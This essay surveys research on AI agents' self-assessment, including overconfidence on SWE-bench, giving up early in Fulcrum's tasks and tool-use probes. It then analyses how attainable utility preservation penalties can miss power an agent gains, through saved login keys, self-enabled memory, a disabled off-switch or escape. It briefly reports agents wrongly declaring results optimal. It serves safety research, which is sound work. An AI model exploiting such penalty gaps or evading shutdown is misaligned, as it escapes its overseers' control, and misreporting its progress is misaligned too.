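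A model can be overconfident and still be good at distinguishing the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that the model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that predicts 99% on every task it solves and 90% on every task it fails has a perfect AUROC, despite being badly overconfident. Most of the models scored above 0.5. Newer and larger models did not generally score higher, though Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

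In a second experiment, models received nine successive job offers, each for one programming task. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per offer. It could see its earlier results. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose, although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve.

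The choices mostly followed the stated probabilities. With a chance *p* of success, the expected profit is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so an agent that cares only about average profit should accept whenever *p* exceeds 50%. The models demanded more, which implies an aversion to risk. If *u*(*w*) is the value of having *w* dollars, a model at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining:

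*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Suppose a model with no winnings has a threshold of 70%. Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 gives *u*(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so the model weighs losing a dollar about 2.3 times as heavily as winning one. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose fairly rationally given their estimates, and that the inflated estimates caused the bad choices. However, each model wrote its percentage and then its decision in the same reply, so the percentage could have influenced the decision. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than if the researchers had asked for them separately.

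In the third experiment, the models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. A separate copy of the model estimated the agent's chance of success. Before the attempt, this copy could read the project's files but not run code. It then saw the agent's work at three points during the attempt and reviewed the finished patch. In another version of the review, the prompt told it to look for bugs first. The table gives the actual success rates and the average estimates as percentages.

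| Model | Actual | Before | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

The paper emphasises the widest gap for finished patches, where Gemini's estimate was 77% and the actual figure was 22%. Gemini's average estimate before the work began was even further off, at 99%.

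Estimates of success fell during the work, and Claude's ended up below its actual success rate. But the falling estimates were little help in predicting which attempts would fail. Claude's confidence fell by an average of 46 points in successful attempts and 38 in failed ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise finds that uncertainty measured partway through long research tasks is of limited use for predicting failure. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model make the estimates, so they measured how a model judges an agent like itself, which may differ from what the working agent expected.

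*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between answering a question and passing it to a stronger system. On 490 maths questions, every model from six families chose to answer more questions than it solved in a separate test. These totals do not show whether the models picked the wrong questions. One fine-tuned model chose to answer 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%, yet 21% of its choices were wrong. Attempting a question it is unsure about also does not prove that a model is overconfident, because the choice depends partly on how bad it considers a wrong answer to be.

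Reinforcement learning improved these choices without reducing the models' ability to solve problems. It also taught them something about their own limits, not just which problems are hard for models in general. On coding problems, the trained models' choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates after controlling for an unrelated model's, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with the unrelated model's success rates after controlling for their own.

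### When the three kinds of evidence disagree

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal states with their use of tools. Its 2,250 main test tasks ranged from easy ones, such as naming the capital of France, to ones that models almost never solve without a tool, such as multiplying numbers in the trillions. When free to choose whether to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on the 750 easy tasks. Yet a probe could predict from a model's internal state, before the model wrote anything, whether it would fail without a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models tested.

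The researchers then used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply, which stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. The internal states therefore contained useful information that the models had not been using.

It is less clear whether this means the model "knows" its limits. Many of the hard tasks contain obvious clues, such as very long numbers, so the probe may have detected the difficulty of the question rather than the model's estimate of its own ability. The probe also learned only to predict failure without a tool, so it provides no evidence that the model encodes how much a tool would help.

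A model's statements about feasibility can also depend on what else the prompt asks for. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested models on physically impossible engineering designs. When asked only about feasibility, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible design in a new set. When asked for a full answer, they reported some of the same designs as "solved". *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a possible mechanism for such cases. On unsolvable maths problems, one pattern of internal activity tracks whether the model recognises the problem as unsolvable, and another tracks whether its reply calls the problem unsolvable. The reply usually follows the second pattern.

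These studies compare kinds of evidence without changing the model's view of itself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed that view directly by fine-tuning models on a few hundred first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version learned from reactions written as if by someone who felt incapable, and another from those of someone who felt capable.

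When both versions had to answer factual questions, they got about the same number right. When they could also reply "I don't know", the version that saw itself as incapable did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. It was also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told its answer was wrong. A model's self-image can therefore hide an ability it still has. The tendency to give up on hard problems was less specific to a sense of being incapable, because it rose with any negative self-image.

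### Learning a hidden judge's taste

In June 2026 Fulcrum Research tested how much an agent's expectations limit its performance on a long task. *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, an earlier Fulcrum post, describes the task. The agent writes instructions for a model that produces pieces of writing, and a judge model scores the pieces by criteria the agent can't see. The agent then studies the scores and revises the instructions. Each score uses one "label" from a fixed budget, and the final instructions are tested on new samples.

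The pieces in the main experiments were poems written by Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 was both the agent and the judge. The experiments used five sets of hidden criteria and budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. Agents with larger budgets used more labels but a smaller share of their budget.

Fulcrum first changed only the prompt. In a short message, it told the agent that it could learn the task from the feedback, that some set of instructions would score around 9, and that a score around 4 was far from the best possible. With 1,000 labels, this message alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale. Opus 4.6 improved less. In a second message, Fulcrum recommended trying very different hypotheses and comparing high-scoring poems with low-scoring ones.

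The researchers then combined both messages with four changes to the scaffold. The table shows what happened with 10,000 labels.

| Change | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work-harder loop | Saves each submission and tells the agent to keep improving it | In 13 of 15 runs, the agent declared that it had run out of useful ideas |
| Submission gate | Tells the agent that the final test unlocks once it has spent 95% of its labels | Agents used nearly all the labels but wasted many on rescoring old instructions |
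| Handoff | After each submission, starts a fresh agent with the saved instructions, a summary and all the earlier results | Among the highest scores |
| Frequent compaction | Summarises the history every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

Agents that declared themselves exhausted had, on average, more than half their labels left. One had used 3,400 labels on more than 60 experiments when it called a result of 5.6 to 5.9 optimal. But combining handoff with the two messages roughly doubled the score at every budget.

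Fresh starts helped even when agents were already using nearly all their labels. With 1,000 labels, Fulcrum told each agent that it had only 200, then replaced it when it submitted, five times in all. Both this method and frequent compaction led agents to use about 2.4 times as many tokens for nearly the same number of labels, and their scores rose. With 100 labels, replacing the agent after every 10 labels worked better than replacing it after every 20.

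Two other ideas failed: a manager agent that divided the budget among several helpers, and a long message that urged the agent to really try but didn't mention the task.

Users could already restart an agent, summarise its history or add a few sentences to its prompt, so the low initial scores mainly reflect a test that left out these methods, rather than a later gain in capability. The evidence comes from one kind of task and may not apply to work such as repairing software, where the agent can often tell whether it has finished.

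### Why the message helped

Fulcrum's explanation is that the message changed the agent's belief about what was feasible. Fulcrum inferred this from behaviour, by comparing scores and resource use, and did not compare agents' estimates of the best possible score.

Greater effort could explain part of the gain. With 10,000 labels, agents that received both messages used about 1.3 times as many tokens as the others but finished with fewer labels, so they were thinking more about each result. However, the message urging agents to try harder failed, which counts against effort as the whole explanation unless the agents ignored that message.

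The message also contained useful information. An agent whose instructions score 4 can't tell from the score alone whether it is close to the limit. If it knows that 9 is possible, it can infer that it has missed something important about what the judge scores highly, and that it should look for a new idea instead of polishing the old one. That would help even an agent that wasn't unduly pessimistic. The message doesn't reveal what the judge scores highly, so it gives the agent much less information than the rules of an unfamiliar game would. But someone with an unsolved problem couldn't honestly promise the agent that a near-perfect answer exists.

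Accurate information works by changing what the agent believes, so the effects of information and belief are hard to separate. A false message would help distinguish them. Suppose the best possible score with some judge is 5, but the researchers tell the agent that it can reach 9. If optimism itself improves the search, the agent should still do better than one without the message. If the gain depends on accurate information, the agent may instead abandon good instructions because they score only 5. Giving an agent without the message 1.3 times as many tokens would test the effect of effort, provided it used them.

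Without such tests, the most likely explanation is that agents learned from the message how far they still had to go and responded by analysing each result more carefully. The experiment by Wu and colleagues makes it more plausible that belief had an effect, but the belief in that experiment was about the model itself, whereas Fulcrum's message was about the task.

### Confident about the present, pessimistic about more work

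Models overestimate their chances of success and also give up too early. Overconfidence can cause them to give up, because an agent decides whether to continue by estimating how much further work would help, and the better it thinks its current answer is, the less it expects to gain. Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance that its finished patches were correct, which left at most 23 percentage points for further work to add. Only 22% were correct, so further work could have added up to 78 points.

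This also applies when the agent knows its score exactly. An agent that scores 5.9 has almost no reason to continue if it thinks the maximum is 6, but it has a good reason if it thinks 9 is possible.

Repeated failure can add to the pessimism. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) analyses a problem-solver who does not know how hard a problem is. Each failure makes the current approach look worse. It also makes the whole problem look harder, which lowers the expected value of untried approaches.

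Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its answer can be improved much further. If it can, each new variation has a 20% chance of helping, and if it can't, a 2% chance. After ten failures in a row, the probability that there is much room for improvement falls from 50% to 12%, and the chance that the next variation will help falls from 11% to 4%, so stopping might be sensible.

The calculation assumes that the ten variations are independent tests. If they are all small changes to one idea, they provide little more evidence than a single failure, and an agent that counts them as ten will give up too soon. This could explain why agents in the work-harder loop declared themselves exhausted, and why fresh starts helped, since a new agent has not just seen a long series of attempts fail. But fresh starts may also have helped because a shorter history is easier for a model to use, and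 Fulcrum's experiments cannot separate these explanations.

A model's low expectations of itself are sometimes correct. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work for set lengths of time on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The longest time requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest. Agents scored the same at both lengths on nearly two-thirds of the tasks, and higher at the longest on about a quarter. Stopping early did matter on some tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36% on one computer task when asked to work for 15 minutes, and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

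### What models know about their tools and scaffolds

In the same study, agents predicted how long they would take to finish each task in their usual harness, with no time limit. The forecasts were too high for 83% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% with GPT-6 Astra and 63% with Fable 5.1. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the actual medians were 6, 10 and 13 minutes respectively. Forecasts were generally longer for tasks that took longer. In a preliminary test, Sol and the earlier Fable 5 also predicted that a skilled person would need about three to four times as long as they would.

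Evidence on whether models know which tools they have is less encouraging. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed parts of the scaffold's instructions to Qwen3-8B. With the full instructions, the model had an 85% chance of starting its reply to a neutrally worded request with a tool call. The chance rose to 95% when the researchers removed the tool descriptions but kept the model's role and the format for calls. With no scaffold instructions, it was almost zero. The format alone was enough to trigger calls, so a call from this model is poor evidence that it represents a particular tool and expects it to help.

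Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, made a different mistake in *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with very long contexts. It scored lower inside Anthropic's Claude Agent scaffold than without it. One possible reason, based on records of the runs, is how the model used the helper agents that the scaffold lets it start. On one set of tasks, it started many of them to collect information about quizzes and assignments but didn't give them the tools they needed, so they found nothing useful and the model had to start over. It had represented the helpers as an option but overestimated what they could do.

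A harder question is whether a model can predict how a change to its setup would affect its performance. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko came close to testing this when they ran Astra and Fable 5.1 in each other's harnesses, but they did not ask the agents to predict the effect of the swap. How each agent responded to a requested working time depended much more on the model than on the harness.

A direct test would describe two setups to a model, ask what score it expects in each, and then run both. ARC-AGI-3 would suit this test because switching from the standard harness to the adapter raised Astra's score by tens of points. A model that expected the same score in both would badly underestimate how much the adapter helps, even if it could describe both harnesses correctly. The test would need new games and unpublished results, since a model could otherwise have learned the answer in training.

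## Power penalties when the agent's model omits options

An agent that underestimates its options may score badly on a test. Underestimating them can also weaken a safety method called attainable utility preservation (AUP), which lowers an agent's reward when its actions change its ability to achieve goals. The agent calculates this power penalty from its own estimates of what it could achieve, so if those estimates leave out an option, it can gain power without being penalized.

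### Two senses of having an option

In *Ability and possibility*, the philosopher Schwarz (2020) discusses Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know its ten-digit combination. Schwarz says that she can open the safe "effectively", because nothing stops her from dialling the right digits, so some decision open to her would result in an open safe. She can't open it "transparently", because that would also require her to know which decision that is.

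Telling Maisy the combination makes her able to open the safe, even though the safe and her fingers stay the same. A prompt can similarly change what an agent can do by naming a command that the agent could already type.

Schwarz contrasts Maisy with Dotty, who wrongly believes that the only door of her room is locked. Dotty can still open the door transparently, because she knows how she would open it if she could. If the room instead had three doors, one of them unlocked, and trying a wrong door set off an alarm and locked the right one, Dotty could get out only by luck. An agent that expects a familiar tool to fail resembles Dotty with one door, and an agent that can't tell which of many commands would work resembles Maisy. Either agent may give the option a low value, and a penalty based on that value will be equally wrong for both.

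An option is findable if the agent's way of learning and searching would lead it to that option from the information it has. Dialling the right digits is an open option for Maisy, but it isn't findable for her. An agent has to find an option before it can represent it.

Philosophers disagree about which options count when we judge a choice. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that options are decisions, such as deciding to try to cross a creek. Hedden describes a hiker, Jane, who is able to ford a raging creek but seriously doubts it. If her options were whatever she is able to do, crossing would be the best of them, yet it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. Her options can't be whatever she believes she can do either, since she might believe she can do something impossible. If they were whatever she knows she can do, then Jane and a twin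 with the same beliefs, facing a creek the twin can't cross, would have different options because of a difference neither could detect.

One of his arguments is that the expected value of crossing averages over what might happen given that Jane crosses, so it gives no weight to the possibility that she tries and fails. Schwarz discusses a similar case in which someone isn't sure that a button is a light switch. That person should evaluate the option of pressing the button, with all its possible results, rather than the option of turning on the light.

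Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies that even decisions depend on the outside world. For anyone making a decision, there could be someone with exactly the same thoughts who is about to be hit by a bus and so can't complete any decision. If people with the same thoughts always had the same options, and nobody had an option they couldn't take, then nobody would ever have any options. Koon gives up the claim that thoughts determine options, and accepts that people can be wrong about which options they have.

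Hedden is judging whether Jane chose sensibly, so her doubts about crossing matter. To know whether she might end up on the far bank, we need to know whether she can actually cross. A power penalty likewise needs to reflect what the agent can actually do, because it is meant to limit what the agent becomes able to do, but it is calculated from the agent's own model of its options.

### Power with and without perfect choices

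Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A goal is a function *R* that gives each state a reward. *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent pursuing *R* could collect from state *s* onward, where a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full amount and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Their measure, POWER, is

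POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)] over a range of goals.

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into a per-step average. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. If it can either stay there or move permanently to one other state, it takes the better of the two, and its POWER is 2/3.

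*V*\* assumes the best possible choices, so POWER counts every open option, even those the agent would never find. According to an appendix to the same paper, this can be odd, since some sequence of choices would have the reader buy a winning lottery ticket. In a talk posted under his username, TurnTrout, Turner gives the example of someone facing a dozen armed soldiers. That person might in theory make a series of twitches that incapacitates anyone who sees it, so POWER would rate them as powerful.

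To fix this, he asks how well a particular learning algorithm could achieve many goals from its present situation. The appendix formalizes this with a function called *pol*, which takes a goal and returns the best plan the agent knows for it. The procedure-relative version of POWER uses the value of that plan instead of the value of the best possible plan.

The appendix illustrates the difference with a world that has an enormous number of actions at each step. From the starting state, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to final state 1 and half to final state 2. On the right, one action leads to state 3, one to state 4, and all the others to state 5. An agent that explores at random soon learns to reach states 1, 2 and 5 but will almost never find the actions that lead to states 3 and 4. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1,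 and the agent cares only about where it ends up, its procedure-relative power is as follows.

| What the agent knows | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The right side has more open options, but an agent that doesn't know about the rare actions has more power on the left. If someone tells it about those actions, its power at the start rises from 0.75 to 0.83 and it has more power on the right, even though the world hasn't changed.

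The two measures therefore respond to different changes in setup.

| Change | POWER, assuming perfect choices | Procedure-relative power |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt explains a command that was already available | unchanged | can rise |
| Fine-tuning improves the model's use of its tools | unchanged | can rise |
| The scaffold adds a tool and describes it | can rise | can rise |
| The scaffold adds a tool but doesn't mention it | can rise | unchanged until the agent finds the tool |

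A new tool doesn't always raise POWER. An agent with a command line can already run any program the machine allows, so separate file-editing tools add nothing for a perfect chooser, though they helped models that were weak with the command line. Memory doesn't raise POWER either, because the agent in Turner's formal model always sees the complete state of the world, so a perfect chooser never needs to remember anything. Real agents do need memory, but the retained reasoning and summaries that raised scores so much in the ARC-AGI-3 games would count only toward procedure-relative power.

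Procedure-relative power is closer to what developers want to know about a released model, but it is harder to specify. A listener at the talk asked how to tell which plans an agent can find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or search time, but admitted that he had no clean answer. Another listener objected that many trained systems, such as one that plays a single video game, don't take a goal as input. A language model fits the definition better because a prompt can give it almost any goal. A benchmark score is then roughly one term in the average, for one goal and one setup.

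### The penalty formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed AUP for agents whose designers may have given them the wrong goal. Suppose a factory robot breaks expensive equipment while pursuing a badly specified goal. Correcting the goal afterward won't bring the equipment back. The designers can't protect the right goal directly, because they don't yet know how to specify it. They therefore give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise any change in its ability to achieve them:

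Penalty(*s*, *a*) = |*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) − *Q*₁(*s*, ∅)| + … + |*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ₙ(*s*, ∅)|.

- *s* is the current state, and *a* is the action the agent is considering.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step.
- *n* is the number of auxiliary goals.
- *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) is the attainable utility for goal 1, meaning the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect if it took action *a* now and then pursued goal 1 as well as possible. The other *Q*s do the same for the other goals.
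- The vertical bars give the size of a difference whether it is a gain or a loss.

The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*)/Scale(*s*).

*R* is the reward for the main goal, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Scale(*s*) is usually the sum of the *Q*(*s*, ∅) values, which makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could already achieve.

Penalising gains in ability, as well as losses, discourages the agent from evading shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing will leave it unable to achieve anything, so hiding from them counts as a gain, which a formula that penalised only losses would not penalise.

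At every step, the formula compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step. Turner and colleagues chose this because other comparisons create bad incentives. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the formula compared the present with a world where the agent had never acted, the agent would be penalized for the rescue at every later step and would have a reason to put the vase back on the belt. Under the step-by-step comparison, doing nothing always carries no penalty.

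The researchers tested AUP in five small grid worlds, where the agent had to avoid side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner and being unable to get it out. An ordinary agent failed three of the five tests, and AUP with a planning model passed them all. The auxiliary goals were random, so they contained no information about which side effects to avoid. The default was 30 goals, but five were enough in the crate world.

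A version without the planning model failed one test by disabling its own off-switch. In a simplified example of this failure, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. So even with perfect estimates, the penalty before scaling is only 1, though the real choice is between staying on and shutting down. The planning version solves the problem by comparing what happens after several steps of doing nothing, by which time the inactive agent is off.

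Turner later became less hopeful about AUP for very capable AI. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he explained that competing developers would be tempted to weaken the penalty a little at a time to get more out of their systems.

### Three ways to gain power without a penalty

These experiments used small simulated worlds, so applying the penalty to language models is an extrapolation. The table illustrates what could go wrong, using three invented cases with one auxiliary goal, completing long tasks. The true values are what the agent would actually achieve with its own way of working, and the penalties are before scaling.

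| Case | Estimated value: act / do nothing | True value: act / do nothing | Penalty from estimates | Penalty from true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gains lasting memory | 0.6 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Operator adds lasting memory | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent exploits a new setup, using old estimates | 0.6 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the first case, the agent has one chance to switch on a memory that lasts from task to task. It doesn't expect the memory to help, so it gives switching it on the same value as doing nothing. In fact its performance would rise to 1.0, because the scaffold would put its old notes back into every prompt whether or not it had seen the use of them. (The chance has to be a single one. If the agent could switch the memory on at the next step too, doing nothing would also be worth nearly 1.0, as with the off-switch.)

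The missing penalty can change what the agent does. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the correct penalty would be 0.67 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.45. If switching on the memory also brought an extra 0.1 of reward for the main goal, the correct penalty would outweigh that gain, but the agent would still favor switching it on because its own estimates leave the penalty out.

An agent that is overconfident about everything, as many language models are about their chances on coding tasks, wouldn't necessarily make this mistake. If both estimates are too high by 0.2, the difference between them is still right. Errors do harm when they affect one estimate more than the other. They can also make the penalty too large, as when an agent overrates a useless tool and is penalized for acquiring it.

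In the second case, the operator installs the memory. The agent now has it whether it acts or not, so both values are 1.0 and the difference is zero, even though the agent can achieve much more than before. Better estimates would not change this, because the formula compares two futures that both include the memory.

The operator's upgrade also reduces the penalty for later changes. It raises Scale(*s*) from 0.6 to 1.0, so a later change of 0.2 in attainable utility incurs a penalty of 0.2λ instead of 0.33λ.

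Comparing the agent with its starting state would detect the upgrade, but the agent would then receive a penalty of 0.4λ at every step it kept the memory, which would give it a reason to delete the memory. In the grid worlds, the version of AUP that used this comparison interfered with a moving pallet that it should have left alone.

In the third case, the operator makes a smaller upgrade, adding a memory that raises the value of doing nothing from 0.6 to 0.7. The agent could now save a login key there and use it in every future task, which would be worth 1.0. Its estimates date from before the upgrade and put both doing nothing and saving the key at 0.6, so the penalty for saving the key is zero. Yet saving the key is the agent's own action and adds 0.3 to what it can achieve, which is the sort of change AUP is meant to penalise.

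### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent calculates its penalty from its own estimates of attainable utility.
2. A new setup can change what the agent could attain, and can change it by different amounts depending on whether the agent acts or does nothing.
3. Estimates fixed at the time of an evaluation do not reflect setups that people introduce later.
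4. Therefore, after such a change, the penalty can leave out power that the agent gains by its own actions.

The first premise is true of AUP as Turner and colleagues built it, since the agent learns the *Q* values from experience, but it isn't true of every possible design. A commenter on TurnTrout's talk distinguished a penalty based on what a perfect maximiser could do in the agent's place from one based on what the agent expects to do itself. The commenter imagined an agent walking toward a button that would make it omnipotent. The agent expects that after one step it would take more, so it heavily penalises the first step, but only if it knows what the button does.

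The second premise needs its clause about different amounts because if a new setup raises both values equally, as in the operator's upgrade to 1.0, the difference stays the same and the old estimates still give the right penalty. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that memory can change what a model achieves, but they support only the first half of the premise because people changed the harness in those tests.

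The third premise is true by definition, so the important question is whether the estimates stay fixed. Fixed weights don't guarantee that, because a language model could read a new tool's description in its prompt and revise its estimates, much as Maisy would revise hers on reading the combination. How accurately models do this is largely unknown.

### Learning new estimates

The agent could relearn its estimates after each change. In support of this, Turner and colleagues prove that the learned penalty converges to the true one with probability 1, assuming a finite number of states and actions, unlimited exploration, and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate.

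Their proof also shows that if every estimate is within δ of its true value, a penalty with *n* auxiliary goals is wrong by at most 2*n*δ before scaling. But δ has to cover the largest error for any action, including actions the agent has never tried, so one overlooked option is enough to make the guarantee useless.

The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes, and learning has to start again with each new setup. In the grid worlds, the agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, or up to 80,000 moves. That was plenty for only five actions. An action that comes up once in a million random moves would have less than an 8% chance of appearing in that many moves.

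Another problem is that this kind of learner finds out an action's value by taking it. That is harmless in a simulation, but an agent that learns the value of permanent access to a company's servers this way will already have that access. Relearning answers the argument only if it happens before the agent acts in the new setup, for example in a sealed copy of it.

### Estimates from an overseer

Someone other than the agent could supply the numbers. An overseer could run the agent on long tasks with and without the memory, find scores of 1.0 and 0.6 respectively, and enter both values in the formula. This would fix the first case even if the agent never understood what the memory was for. The best results in the grid worlds also depended on outside help, because the researchers gave the planning agents perfect models of their worlds.

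For a language model, however, both measurements would be lower limits, so the difference between them could be too small or too large. Suppose the overseer measures 0.8 with the memory and 0.6 without it. If better prompts would raise only the first score, to 0.95, the true difference is 0.35 rather than 0.2. If they would raise only the second score, to 0.78, the true difference is 0.02. The overseer therefore has to put as much effort into eliciting the agent's abilities without the memory as with it.

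Assuming the best possible choices, as POWER does, ensures that no option is left out, but assuming a more capable agent can also make the penalty smaller. An agent that always chose perfectly and had a command line could build its own memory within a few steps. Its attainable utility might be 0.99 with the operator's memory and 0.98 without it, so the penalty for acquiring that memory would be tiny, even though the memory greatly changes what the actual agent can do.

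The most useful estimates would assume an agent about as capable as the best version users are likely to build. To produce them, an overseer has to forecast future prompts and scaffolds. Developers face the same problem when they try to bound a model's later performance with pre-release tests.

### Options the agent can't find

Perhaps an option doesn't need a penalty if the agent can't find it. The agent that sees no value in the memory has no reason to look for it. Turner similarly says in the interview with Filan that an agent won't pursue plans for gaining power if it can't conceive of them or doesn't know how to carry them out.

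This is a good reply if the worry is that an agent will seek power deliberately. But AUP is also supposed to prevent side effects, and an agent can gain power as a side effect. It might save a login key just because that makes its current task slightly quicker, without seeing what else the key could do.

Now suppose that a month later a user writes a prompt that explains how to use the key. The estimated value of the agent's position correctly rises from 0.6 to 1.0, but it rises whether or not the agent acts next, so the penalty is still zero. The penalty was also zero when the agent saved the key, because the estimates were wrong then. The formula now even favours keeping the key, because AUP penalises losses as well as gains, and deleting the key would incur a penalty of 0.4 before scaling.

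An option the agent cannot find is therefore harmless only until someone supplies the means to find it, and by then the agent may already have the access it needs. Users of released models often supply such means by writing better prompts and scaffolds. Turner describes a similar case, in which a confined agent thinks escape is too hard and would see itself as having much more power only after someone lets it out.

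### Gains that come from the operator

A penalty of zero is correct in the second case, because the operator installed the memory and AUP is designed to penalize the agent only for what its own actions change. A developer who also wants to limit the agent's total power needs a separate check, such as testing the agent with the new memory before installing it permanently. This reasoning doesn't apply to the other two cases, where the agent itself switches on the memory or saves the key.

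The line between the two is less clear when the agent influences the operator. If the agent asks for the memory and the operator agrees, the gain should count because the agent made the request. But the penalty will include it only if the agent's model predicts that the operator will agree and the comparison extends far enough ahead to cover the memory's arrival.

Comparing afresh at every step creates a problem, which Filan raises with an example from the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind is about to blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Closing the door would save the vase and preserve the agent's ability to do things with it, so the formula penalises closing the door. The same could happen with the request for memory. Once the operator has agreed and the agent's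 estimates include the memory, the agent will receive it if it does nothing, so withdrawing the request would be penalised.

Turner had wanted the comparison to leave room for people to respond to the agent's actions, for instance by correcting it or shutting it down. He agreed that the formula doesn't distinguish such responses from the wind, and he didn't know of a clean way to separate them. Granting the agent's request is also a human response, so a formula that leaves room for such responses will also tend not to penalize any power that the agent persuades people to give it, as long as the agent didn't foresee that they would.
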